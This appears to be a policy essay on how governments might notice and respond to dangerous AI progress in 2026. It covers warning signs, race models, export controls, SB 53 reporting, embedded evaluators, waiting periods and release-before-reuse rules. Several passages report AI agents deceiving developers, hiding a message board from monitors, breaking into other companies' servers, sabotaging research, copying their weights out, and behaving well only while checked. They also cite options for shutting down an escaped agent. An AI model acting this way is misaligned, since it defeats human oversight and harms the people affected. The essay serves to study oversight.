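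Peter Barnett and Amodei disagree about how much evidence of danger governments should wait for. Amodei wants binding tests now, with a power to block dangerous models, but would save more aggressive measures until more extreme dangers emerge, because rules written too early tend to miss their target. Barnett thinks there may never be a clear signal. Nobody knows how many scattered chips are too many, or what a model will be able to do before someone trains it, so governments may discover only afterwards that they have passed a point of no return. He therefore wants them to start with fairly cheap preparations, such as tracking chips and developing ways to monitor their use. Amodei also wants to prepare for a faster response, so they may agree more about what to do this year than about when to prohibit anything.

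The argument is strongest for the strict international limits Barnett has in mind. He accepts that rules based on legal liability or on reporting test results may not need such close monitoring of chips. A government that could no longer stop all dangerous training could still punish a careless company, though that would help little if the harm were irreversible.

### What the arithmetic leaves out

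The formula assumes that r stays constant, but r should rise if AI helps to improve AI. Suppose that research covers the first 8 of the 24 units at the old pace, the next 8 at double speed and the last 8 at triple speed. The company reaches the danger in less than 15 months, and with a three-month lag outsiders have less than 12. An outsider who assumed that research would continue at the speed measured when the sign appeared would have expected 21. A government that estimates its remaining time from the present rate will tend to overestimate it.

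Progress might also come in jumps. If a new training method adds ten units overnight while research is running at double speed, outsiders lose five months, and no earlier measurement could have predicted the loss. A big enough jump could carry a model past the sign and the danger together, leaving no time to react. Yudkowsky compares chimpanzees and humans to argue that something like this could happen. Shortages of computing power could instead slow research down, in which case the table is too pessimistic.

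L is also less simple than the formula suggests. It can be shorter than the time between internal use and public release, because a company can disclose what an unreleased model does, as Anthropic partly did by giving METR access. It can also include time when the company does not yet understand the sign. OpenAI did not understand the agents' message board for much of the time before the public heard of it.

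Finally, the formula counts the danger from the day a company has a dangerous model. This suits the fear that an internal model will escape or mislead its makers, in which case a delay before release leaves outsiders less time. If the danger is that criminals will misuse a public model, the delay postpones the danger as well as the warning. When the lag is the same for both, L drops out, and outsiders in the double-speed case have 12 months instead of 9. They have more than 12 if the company tests the dangerous model for longer than it tested the earlier one.

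This helps only if some weaker model gave a warning first. If the first widely available agent that can do great harm is also the first to show that it can, there is no time to prepare between the warning and the danger. In *AI 2027*, outside evaluators get Agent-3-mini a week before its release. OpenBrain keeps that model on its own servers and can cut users off, but if a company published the weights of such a model, anyone with a small cluster could keep running it.

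An agent that could acquire computing power and copy itself without human help would be even harder to recall. Barnett mentions a report from RAND, a policy research organisation, on how governments might shut one down. The options include disabling electronics over a wide area with a nuclear-style electromagnetic pulse and trying to turn off the global internet. Barnett thinks even these might not work, partly because some data centres are shielded against such pulses.

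## Whether warnings lead to action

Extra reaction time helps only if somebody uses it. Political scientists have looked for responses to many kinds of disaster and have often found none. Yet people on both sides of the dispute over ordering usually assume that a clear warning sign will bring a response, so they argue about which order would produce better signs.

### Disasters that change laws

John Kingdon, who interviewed Washington officials about how issues reach the government's agenda, described three separate processes in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984). Officials notice problems. Specialists draft and revise proposals, often for years before anyone wants them. Elections and shifts in public mood change what politicians will vote for. A law becomes likely when all three line up, which Kingdon called a policy window. A disaster can open the window by making a problem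 hard to ignore, but it doesn't produce a proposal or the votes to pass one.

Thomas Birkland's *After Disaster* (1997) gives a stricter definition of the "focusing event", a sudden disaster that puts an issue on the agenda. It is rare, it does harm or points to greater harm to come, the harm falls mainly on one place or group, and policymakers learn of it at about the same time as the public. By this definition, gradual job losses and a steady rise in the speed of a company's research are not focusing events, because neither is sudden. The attack on Hugging Face comes close, but the misbehaviour inside OpenAI in May does not, because neither officials nor the public knew of it.

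The *Exxon Valdez* oil spill of March 1989 is a standard example of an event that changed the law. Congress had argued for about 14 years over who should pay for spills, but it passed the Oil Pollution Act unanimously 17 months after the tanker ran aground in Alaska. The act raised shipowners' liability and required new tankers to have double hulls.

In December 2012 a gunman killed 20 children and six adults at Sandy Hook Elementary School in Connecticut. The shooting was also sudden, horrifying and immediately known to everyone, and senators soon proposed extending background checks on gun buyers. Four months after the shooting, the proposal received 54 votes in the Senate, six short of the 60 it needed. Opponents of gun control were well organised before and after the shooting, whereas few politicians wanted to defend the oil companies in 1990.

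Birkland found that events matter most where organised groups are ready to use them. Environmental groups used oil spills in this way, but earthquakes had no comparable lobby and mostly mobilised technical experts. By 2026 there were many campaigners and draft bills on AI, but the US president opposed slowing the industry, so the political part of Kingdon's scheme was the weakest.

### The lesson of Covid

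Nate Soares, who then led the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thought the world had already tested whether warnings work. In *Warning shots probably wouldn't change the picture much*, Soares (2022) recalls telling people in the effective altruism movement, many of whom worry about AI, to practice on pandemic policy by trying to get governments to ban gain-of-function research, which makes pathogens more dangerous in order to study them.

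He thought this should have been far easier than restraining AI. Covid had killed tens of millions of people and cost trillions of dollars. Public money often pays for the laboratories, and by his rough account the only people pushing for the research were half a dozen scientists who found it interesting. AI has enormous economic interests behind it, and the case for expecting catastrophe from it is more abstract. Yet despite what he called a valiant effort, campaigners against the research had achieved "approximately nothing". He argued that if governments fail at the easier problem after a real disaster, nobody should count on them to solve the harder one after a near miss.

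Soares considered two reasons for more optimism. One was that AI might need only small or imprecise help from governments, a view he said he did not understand. The other was that the people giving good advice might still be too junior, and would carry more weight by the 2040s. He had some sympathy with the second view but doubted that good advisers make much difference.

Some well-informed commenters objected to the post. One listed strong government responses to other threats, including the September 11 attacks, the Y2K bug, asteroids, and loose nuclear weapons in the former Soviet Union. In some cases governments acted before any harm occurred. The commenter thought a response depends on whether the danger affects decision-makers personally, whether the harm is sudden, and whether officials already have options to choose from. A commenter in Britain had found pandemic policy fairly easy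 to influence. Others asked what the valiant effort had involved. The best-documented failure in the thread was the removal of $30 billion for pandemic preparedness from President Biden's main spending bill, which the commenter who described it blamed on a lack of grassroots support. Another commenter noted that campaigners outside the movement expect major legislation to take six to ten years.

A defender of Soares replied that these cases miss his point. Soares thinks controlling AGI is harder than anything governments have ever managed, so a response as good as the one to Y2K would not be enough.

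Covid is also a poor test of whether legible evidence leads to action. Scientists still dispute whether the virus came from a laboratory or from animals, and if it came from animals, the pandemic is weak evidence about gain-of-function research. A better test would have been a pandemic that everyone could trace to an experiment. One commenter had asked whether a restriction on the research within a year would change Soares's mind. A restriction came in May 2025, when President Trump ordered a pause in federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function experiments. "Approximately nothing" was therefore too strong, but the pause came more than five years after the pandemic began, and even the most hopeful case in the reaction-time table leaves only 27 months.

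The dispute over Covid's origin also shows that people can draw different conclusions from the same event. The writer Gwern raised this problem after an early Microsoft chatbot threatened its users. A comment on *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* quotes his view that a warning shot is "a conclusion, not a fact or observation". Some people see a dangerous tendency where others see a minor bug, and because nothing terrible happened, neither group has to change its mind.

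### A race that ignores the size of the disaster

Suppose everyone does agree about the danger. They might still carry on. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, David Tan, a finance researcher, models two rivals, such as the United States and China, each deciding whether to deploy AGI first. The one that deploys pays a cost I. With probability π the system is safe and the leader wins a prize worth V. Otherwise there is a catastrophe that costs each rival D, including the one that held back. In the simplest version the follower wins nothing, so the expected payoffs are

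Leader: πV − (1 − π)D − I

Follower: −(1 − π)D

The loss from a catastrophe, D, reduces a rival's payoff equally whether it leads or follows, so leading is better whenever πV is greater than I, however large D is.

For example, let I be 10, π be 0.8 and D be 100. A rival will race to deploy once the prize exceeds 12.5 (I divided by π). But deploying is better than doing nothing only if the prize exceeds 37.5, and it benefits the two rivals taken together only above 62.5. Between 12.5 and 37.5, each rival would deploy even though it expects to lose by doing so, because it expects to lose more if the other goes first. Tan calls this the "suicide region". Now suppose a limited disaster convinces both rivals that the loss from a catastrophe would be 200.

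| Smallest prize at which | D = 100 | D = 200 |
|---|---|---|
| A rival races to deploy | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| Deploying is better for the leader than doing nothing | 37.5 | 62.5 |
| Deploying benefits both rivals together | 62.5 | 112.5 |
| A rival races if it thinks the other's system is slightly less safe (π = 0.75) | 6.25 | 0 |

The race continues after the warning and becomes more harmful. A rival that trusts its own safety work more than its competitor's will race harder, because it now has a bigger disaster to prevent by winning. Tan attributes this kind of reasoning to the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI.

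Tan argues that a warning can still slow the race if it leads someone to change the payoffs, and he proposes two ways to do so. A regulator could require each developer to post a large deposit, which the developer forfeits if it deploys without an independent safety certificate. Only the leader bears that cost, so it does not cancel. In the example, a deposit of 200 would raise the racing point from 12.5 to 62.5, the level that is best for both. Tan concedes that nobody could post twice the cost of a global catastrophe, but a deposit of 50 would still raise it to 25. Alternatively, a treaty could guarantee the follower a share of the prize, and a 40 per cent share would have the same effect as the deposit of 200. He expects little from voluntary pauses because they do not change the payoffs.

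The cancellation assumes that if one side waits, the other will deploy anyway, which many people would reject. In a nuclear standoff, a side that holds fire can expect to survive, so the prospect of a more destructive war deters an attack. With the same numbers, the threshold for striking is 37.5, and it rises with D. Researchers at RAND reached a similar result for AGI in 2025. In their model, mutual restraint is stable if the harm from a misaligned system exceeds the advantage of being first. Tan replies that their model describes rivals who have yet to start racing, while his describes rivals who already are. Much depends on whether each side believes the other would stop. A warning that both had seen, and that each knew the other had seen, might change that belief, which is another reason to value common knowledge.

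Warnings can also provide a different kind of information from the kind Tan considers. The attack on Hugging Face revealed little about how bad a catastrophe would be, but a good deal about how poorly a leading company controlled its agents. In the model, that lowers π rather than raising D. If π fell from 0.8 to 0.4, the racing point would double from 12.5 to 25, so the warning would deter some deployments. It would still deter far too few, because with π at 0.4 and D at 100, deploying would be better than doing nothing only above 175.

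The winner-takes-all assumption also fits late 2026 badly, when several companies sell strong models and second place is worth a great deal of money. Tan expects AGI to be different because it would give its owner dominance in every field, including war. If he is wrong, the follower's share is well above zero and the pressure to race is lower from the start.

### What governments did in 2026

The year's measures came mostly from the United States government, and they offer a rough check on both theories.

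In April, Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview because of its skill at hacking. By early May, the White House was considering a working group that could oversee tests of powerful models before release, according to *White House working group on AI* (Hardin, 2026), a statement from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk. The institute called Mythos "a wakeup call".

On 12 June the Commerce Department went much further when Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed an "is-informed letter", which tells a company that it needs an export licence for a particular item. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls this an unprecedented extension of export controls to AI models and access to them. Anthropic needed a licence before any foreigner anywhere, including its own employees, could use its Mythos and Fable models, and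 it disabled access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. On 30 June Lutnick wrote that the company no longer needed a licence, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

The letter was most likely prompted by an ability that a company had found in its own model and announced, but the exact cause cannot be shown. No consumer harm or wave of job losses preceded it. The government did not publish the letter, and Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) relies on Anthropic's description of it as citing "national security authorities". Anthropic had released Fable 5 only three days before the letter, so the release looks like the trigger. However, Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5* (2026) notes that an executive order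 of 2 June came before the letter, so officials may already have been preparing something. Restricting foreigners also fits a fear of rival states at least as well as a fear of losing control of the models. Whatever the motive, the leading company faced a burden for 18 days that its competitors did not, as Tan's model requires.

The FRONTIER Act's sponsors drafted it before the attack on Hugging Face but introduced it two days after OpenAI admitted responsibility, so the introduction date is a misleading guide to what prompted the bill. Trahan attributed her support to Mythos. Her explanation is the most direct evidence of what caused any of the year's measures, although politicians do not always explain their motives fully. The case fits Kingdon's account, in which proposals often exist before the events that draw attention to them.

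On 20 September, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security, according to *Bessent*, an Associated Press report (Sedensky, 2026). After a summit in Washington that week, the United States and China announced a channel for telling each other about AI incidents and a dialogue about risks and benefits. *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (Wu, 2026) reports that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, but that some experts still thought such steps towards cooperation important.

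The word "incidents" suggests that officials had the summer's break-ins in mind. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) also reports that the agreement followed weeks of calls from prominent people in technology and politics for stricter regulation. Neither government publicly named an event as the reason. The channel might make each side a little more confident that the other would respond to a shared danger. But it doesn't reduce the reward for getting ahead in AI, and Trump was still resisting calls to slow down, arguing that China would catch up. In mid-November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public information on who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

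Three days after the summit statements, the six companies signed the Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement with the White House ("super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI). Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers of control. Companies should monitor their models' abilities and alignment during training and use, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an outside auditor to check it too, and have independent directors oversee all of this. They should also prevent their models from hacking into systems in unintended ways.

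Given that last clause, events inside companies best explain the accord. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, all signatories, had already disclosed incidents of this kind, and *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) presents the accord as Washington's response to them. The response was mild, with Trump calling the agreement "morally binding" and telling companies to police themselves. *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president said the administration prefers working with AI companies to regulating them. Dario Amodei signed the accord but called it only "a start".

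Basu also writes that, around that day, OpenAI presented products designed to act more independently and was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. A leaked Anthropic prospectus set out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion while warning investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". The companies had acknowledged the danger, but the potential financial reward was as large as ever, which is much what Tan would predict. One partial exception is that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company would delay selling shares to the public until it could "make confident safety decisions".

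Two more bills were before Congress or in draft by early December, and unlike the accord they would bind companies. Hashim and colleagues write that Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require government approval before a company releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. This liability comes closest to Tan's remedy, although companies would pay after the harm instead of posting a deposit beforehand. The attack on Hugging Face fits the liability provision almost exactly, but that is weak evidence that the attack prompted it, because lawyers had proposed liability for AI developers for years. The revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. None of the three bills was law on 4 December, and the SAFE AI Act had a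 single Republican backer.

The measures aimed at the most capable models mostly followed warning signs from inside the companies, and none was mainly about jobs. This is partly because the list covers only measures aimed at those models. Fear for jobs would more naturally lead to retraining schemes or tax changes, and consumer harm led to lawsuits by eight states. Before those lawsuits, California legislators worried about teenagers' suicides had passed rules for companion chatbots in 2025. Those rules address harm that people had already seen and don't cover agents that escape their tests.

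### Powers prepared beforehand

Commerce could act quickly against Anthropic because export law already gave it the power to. But export law restricts users by nationality, so it didn't cover an American criminal or a badly aligned agent inside the company. In an emergency, a government will use the powers it already has, even if they don't suit the problem.

Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, want governments to find such mismatches in advance. Most governments rank dangers by likelihood and impact and prepare for the ones that score highest, which works badly when nobody can estimate the likelihood. Pandemic influenza topped Britain's risk register from 2008 to 2020, but its pandemic plans did not allow for a virus that people without symptoms could spread. Britain's security risk assessment leaves out emerging dangers more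 than two years away, including many that worry AI researchers.

One approach starts from what a government must be able to do. For example, officials can ask today who would detect an unreleased model copying itself to rented computers, which agency would take charge, and what law would let that agency order the cloud provider to shut the machines down. They can do this without forecasting when it will happen. If-then commitments work in a similar way for companies, and Mengesha and colleagues argue that states need their own version, with people, money and legal authority in place well before anyone crosses a threshold.

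The researchers tried the method on four kinds of crisis, which were loss of control, concentration of power, biological attack and cyberattack. They divided each kind into eight scenarios using three yes-or-no questions, such as whether someone intended the harm. They judged that in most cases a government could not use a given capability in time unless it had prepared beforehand. Existing institutions offered some help with biological and cyber crises, but much less with loss of control. Some loss-of-control scenarios required 12 of the 13 capabilities they rated, so a single gap could ruin the response.

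These results are tentative. The team rated only 13 of 65 capabilities, each at most twice, and did the rating itself. The results are still plausible, because health agencies and cybersecurity centres have decades of practice, while no agency has ever had to shut down an AI system that was resisting. Encouragingly, the ability to mobilise institutions and to act jointly with other countries ranked near the top under almost every strategy considered, so a government could start there before deciding how worried to be. Containing a system already in use was needed less often, but when needed, it was more likely to be decisive.

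Preparation also affects whether people recognise a warning. *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* describes its author's strong reaction to ChatGPT and attributes it to years spent working out what such a system would imply. Others saw the same release and drew no conclusion. *Preparing for a warning shot* says that almost nobody in AI safety is planning what to do after one, especially an ambiguous one.

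A vivid event can distort preparation too. Mengesha and colleagues point out that 12 of the 15 national planning scenarios the United States drew up in the years after September 11 concerned terrorism, which skewed the list of capabilities the government thought it needed. Governments that plan around the events of the summer of 2026 might become good at catching agents that break into other companies' servers but remain unready for an agent that behaves well only while someone is checking.

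## Ways to make internal progress visible

Governments cannot prepare for a model they don't know about. When millions of people use an AI system, their use produces evidence about it, but in a science-first world somebody has to demand that evidence or negotiate for it. Governments could require companies to report on their internal models. Companies could also let independent evaluators work alongside their staff, wait before using a new model to build the next one, or release the model to the public before using it that way. Two American states have passed reporting laws, and Anthropic and OpenAI began admitting evaluators in autumn 2026. Anthropic has also promised a short wait before reuse, but public release before reuse is still only a proposal.

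### Reports to regulators

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both cover some of what companies do with models they have not released. Lawfare notes that both laws spare companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue, though startups say the laws still burden them. Under SB 53, a large developer must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, including risks from its own use of its models. It must also send a summary of its assessments of those internal risks to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months. The public does not see these summaries because the law exempts them from public-records requests.

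SB 53 also gives a company 15 days to report a "critical safety incident". Most of the listed incidents involve death, injury or catastrophic damage. The exception is a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. The attack on Hugging Face injured nobody, so it would probably have counted only as deception, and lawyers could have argued for weeks about whether it had materially increased the risk. A deadline also has no effect until the company understands what it has found. New York gives companies 72 hours, but even a one-hour deadline would not have produced a report in May, because OpenAI's leaders did not know about the agents' message board.

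*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* identifies three weaknesses in the American and European rules of 2025. It is often unclear which internal systems the rules cover. Companies assess a model at fixed moments, although internal models keep changing. Regulators also depend on the companies for nearly all their information. The EU AI Act illustrates the first weakness. Its duties begin when a company places a model on the market, and its preamble excludes models used purely for internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others. It is unclear whether this exclusion applies to a research agent that improves the company's next commercial model.

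More detailed company reports might help. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, a paper for the machine learning conference ICML, argues that companies have little guidance on what to say. It sorts the useful information into capabilities, usage, safety mitigations and governance, and weighs the benefits and risks of disclosing each. A company might report what share of research tasks its agents complete, how many agents it runs, which of them it monitors, and who can order a training run to stop. The framework is meant for both public documents and the private periodic reports required by SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

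Some of this would be risky to publish. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) accepts that secrecy sometimes improves security, and compares the problem to reporting a software flaw to its maker before making it public. It recommends that companies at least disclose how they decide whether to build a larger model and how they will handle dangerous abilities. It also recommends much stronger whistleblower protection, to give the public some assurance that companies follow their own policies.

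Quarterly reports are also slow. A company that crosses a dangerous line the day after it files a report can wait three months to mention it, and in that time it would make six months' worth of progress at double the old pace. The report then goes to an office that mostly deals with wildfires and earthquakes, whose staff may not know what to make of it. Amodei's latest proposals would fix part of this. According to Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he wants companies to assess the risks each time they start training a new frontier model or using it internally, and to disclose serious incidents publicly. (Eli Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, and supports both ideas.)

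### Evaluators inside the company

Even a frank report contains only what the company chooses to disclose. Anthropic's risk reports and model documentation run to hundreds of pages, but Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, highlights Amodei's admission that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". He proposes embedded evaluators, independent assessors who work inside the company with access like an employee's.

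In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) committed Anthropic in September to having outside evaluators work inside the company, without waiting for competitors. The evaluators would check whether Anthropic keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both its training process and its finished models. Amodei compares them to the supervisors whom bank regulators sometimes place among a bank's staff. The comparison slightly overstates their independence, since a bank, unlike Anthropic, cannot choose its regulator.

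Access during training matters because testing the finished model comes too late for some dangers. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such a test could not have caught the problem behind the attack on Hugging Face, because that problem arose much earlier in development. Some risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every place where agents run, which evaluators can't learn by questioning a model. An evaluator at OpenAI in May might have seen the message board and, unlike the team that did see it, would have had no other job than to assess the risk.

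By mid-October Anthropic had given six people from METR access to the company. IT之家's *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限* (2026) reports that the six have company laptops, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessors. Anthropic does not pay METR, which refuses donations from AI companies and their employees. Critics still see a possible conflict of interest, point to failures in the auditing industry, and want stronger government oversight.

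Other evaluators may find independence harder. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should not own shares in the company or depend on it financially. It also lists the consultancy Accenture as an evaluator. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Accenture also helps businesses and governments deploy AI. It may well do careful work, but a business partner has more to lose from an unwelcome finding than a charity does. The partnership announcement also says that nobody has yet set standards for what evaluators may see, how they should report, or who should pay them.

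#### Who controls the redactions

Outsiders learn only what evaluators are free to publish, and the terms have improved quickly. For a review that METR published on 20 October, Anthropic could veto publication or remove any passage, although Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) say in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that it removed nothing. For METR's November review of automated research, Anthropic could remove any non-public information. It has less control over what embedded evaluators publish. Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, quotes Anthropic as saying that it cannot veto publication and can remove only material in narrow, predefined categories, such as customer data, legally privileged documents and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly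 whether it thinks a redaction was justified, provided it does not reveal what Anthropic removed.

Under these terms, Anthropic may still withhold the evidence that readers missed most in November. It had removed estimates of algorithmic progress, and it still describes information about training and computing power as commercially sensitive. If such estimates fall within one of the narrow categories, the public will again see the conclusion without the figures, although METR could now complain. The first full report under the new terms should show whether Anthropic will publish them.

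Evaluators also have reasons to be tactful. In a pilot earlier in 2026, METR let companies withdraw without a public announcement, according to its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. The companies also had some interesting supporting details removed, and METR did not always flag the removals because it judged that they did not affect its conclusions. METR admits that its work depends on good relations with the companies and that this shaped the pilot. An evaluator that could lose its access will probably hesitate to criticize a company harshly, even when nobody has the right to delete the criticism.

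OpenAI has offered less access. On 16 November it announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of partners but argues that the terms fall short of the employee-level access Sam Altman promised in September. Each assessor sees what its project requires. METR, for example, will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run and may set its own priorities within it.

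Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months. OpenAI may ask them to remove confidential information, including evidence behind their conclusions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This restriction could be serious, because an employee's unease may be the first sign that something is wrong. Apollo may, however, report that OpenAI refused to confirm a point.

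#### What evaluators can conclude

Cotra doubts that anyone is ready to audit AI companies. Auditors check claims against standards, and companies rarely make claims about risk that are precise enough to check. Nobody has a settled way to measure whether a model might try to undermine human control, and a model that does well on an alignment benchmark may only have learned to do well on that benchmark. Without a reliable measure, evaluators would be offering their opinions, which are a poor basis for a safety standard.

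Apollo's project at OpenAI partly answers her. It will test four claims chosen in advance, including that training did not reward models for subverting their developer and that monitors would detect the reasoning behind any attempt. Evidence could disprove a claim like that. Apollo has also promised to list the questions it could not assess. This lets outsiders compare what the evaluators set out to learn with what they learned, though it doesn't produce the missing science.

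Embedded evaluations are also slow. METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic and Apollo spent four months at OpenAI. If AI progress doubled in speed, four months would cover what used to be eight months of progress. Evaluators could report an incident much faster than they could finish an assessment, if their contracts allow it, but they can't make a company act on what they find. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluation may achieve little if the findings have little influence on decisions about developing new models.

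### Waiting before building the next model

Amodei has also proposed giving evaluators and governments more time. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes five principles for legislation, including a speed limit to prevent "full" recursive self-improvement, in which models build their own successors with no human intervention or understanding. Companies have used AI for years for routine work such as writing data-filtering code, so a law needs to distinguish this from the dangerous extreme. Amodei suggests a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which a company could not use a significantly more capable model to improve future models. A government agency could then extend the period substantially.

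Anthropic has promised a shorter version as an experiment. For 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research aimed at making future models more capable.

Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, thought the offer barely deserved comment. He had earlier compared Amodei's plan to slowing a car from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) changes the 50 to 85. He supposes that a model nobody can stop is six generations of Claude away, and that all progress halts during each 14-day wait. The waits would then add up to 84 days, or less than three months.

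His calculation is deliberately generous to Anthropic. A company that isn't allowed to use its newest model can still do research with the previous one, so progress slows during the wait but doesn't stop. Lifland's group tries to account for this in a forecasting model.

| Waiting period | Häggström's sum, six generations | Lifland's median delay to full automation of AI research | Lifland's median delay to automation of nearly all office work |
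|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 84 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | 12 to 18 months | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

The bottom figure in Häggström's column applies his method to Amodei's longer period. The two methods measure delays to different events, and Lifland stresses that his estimates are very uncertain. They assume the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement, which is more than Amodei proposed. Under a narrower rule, a company could improve its models in steps too small to count as "significantly" more capable. Even so, the estimates suggest the proposal would cause a delay of a few months at most. Lifland still calls it a good first step and thinks the 14 days would be useful practice. He would prefer a longer wait, with caps on the computing power that companies devote to AI research. He thinks the best course is to pause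 that research as soon as possible while trying to negotiate an international slowdown with China.

Häggström also objects that Amodei won't adopt the longer wait unless competitors do the same. He thinks anyone on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay it, whatever others do. Amodei argues for moving with the industry because a leading company can influence its rivals to adopt safer practices, while a company that falls behind has less influence. The influence comes from competing for the same staff and customers. He also fears that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first. Much therefore depends on whether competitors copy Anthropic. After Amodei proposed embedded evaluators, Altman endorsed them but delivered a weaker version, which partly supports both men.

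A wait is useful only if someone examines the model during it and reports what they found. If a company trains a model in secret and waits 90 days in secret before putting it to work, outsiders learn nothing. METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic would fit inside a 90-day wait but not a 60-day one, and 14 days would allow only a quick look. The outside investigation of OpenAI's agents also needed more than one visit. The rule also needs someone inside the company to check that its researchers have not used the new model early, which is one reason Amodei calls embedded evaluators the key to verifying any promise to slow down.

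### Release before reuse

Patel would amend the waiting period in Amodei's proposal so that a company could not use a model to build its successor until the public had been able to use it for at least 90 days. Brinton's simpler version would let companies use only publicly released models for internal research. He sets no waiting period, so a company could release a model and start using it to build its successor the next day. He concedes that this would not slow the industry enough by itself, but thinks it would preserve the companies' revenue and the American lead over China.

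Either rule would give a science-first world some of the outside scrutiny that wide use brings in a generality-first one. Journalists, academics, foreign governments and teenagers could all try a model before it helped build the next one. Most of the lead that Brinton measured at Anthropic would disappear, since a company could keep a stronger model for testing but could not use it for research. Patel also hopes that the rule would alert governments, make developers learn from failures in ordinary use, and stop one company from quietly accumulating enormous power.

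His main argument is that a model too dangerous to release to the public is also too dangerous to use for building its successor. If a company doubts that its monitors would catch a user making a biological weapon, he sees no reason to trust them to catch agents secretly corrupting the next model's training data. He regards the problems a company must solve before release as a subset of those it must solve before it lets a model do AI research.

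The argument works well when the danger comes from the model. An agent that hides its mistakes or breaks out of its test environment is no safer when an employee is instructing it, and inside the company it is closer to the code and training data of the next model. METR warned in 2025 that internal agents could sabotage research or copy their own weights to outside computers, and that a test just before release does nothing to catch this. Companies may also take fewer precautions internally. Gioino (2026) reports in *We can't trust them completely* that the researchers Alan Chan and Sam Manning say companies have often not applied safeguards to their internal models.

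It works much less well when the danger comes from the user. Suppose one person in a million would use a model to make a biological weapon if they could. A product with 500 million users would have about 500 of them, while a company with 5,000 employees would have a 1 in 200 chance of having one. A model that obeys everyone could therefore be a disaster if released to the public but a fairly safe research assistant. This comparison leaves out some points in Patel's favour. Employees can often use a model without its filters, one of them might steal it, and METR's list of internal dangers includes staff who misuse a model for ideological reasons. But the difference in numbers is so large that a model can be unsafe for the public without being unsafe for research.

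Patel accepts that companies should take the time to build filters against weapons and cyberattacks before release. If a company could not make them good enough, his rule would stop it from using the model for research, however well the model behaved. That might usefully slow the industry. But every week spent improving the filters would also delay the next model, which would put companies under more pressure to release a dangerous model early. A regulator would have to judge whether the filters were ready, which brings back the slow and disputed decisions that a simple rule was meant to avoid.

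A public model can also help a company's rivals, including foreign ones. They could use it for their own AI research while its maker waited out the 90 days, or train cheaper models to imitate it. Patel suggests that released models might refuse to do frontier machine learning research. This would at least partly protect the company's lead, but it would also hide the ability that outsiders most need to know about. Customers would see that the model writes excellent software but could only guess how much it was speeding up work inside the company.

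Public use also tests the model under different conditions from internal use. OpenAI's models could be far less likely to break into infrastructure under ChatGPT's usual instructions, so three months of ordinary office work might reveal little about how thousands of copies would behave on an impossible research problem. Some customers run large groups of agents on hard tasks, and their experience would be useful, but a company could discourage them with high prices or low usage limits. A release rule would have to specify how many people must be able to use the model and at what price. Otherwise, a company with little computing power to spare could comply by selling access to very few customers.

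### How legible the evidence would be

The five tests of a legible warning sign separate the four instruments fairly clearly.

| | Private reports | Embedded evaluators | Waiting period | Release before reuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outsiders can see it | Only officials | Yes, when the evaluators publish | No, unless someone examines the model and publishes | Yes, apart from what safeguards and refusals hide |
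| They can trace it to AI | If the company has | Yes, usually | Only through such an examination | Yes, usually |
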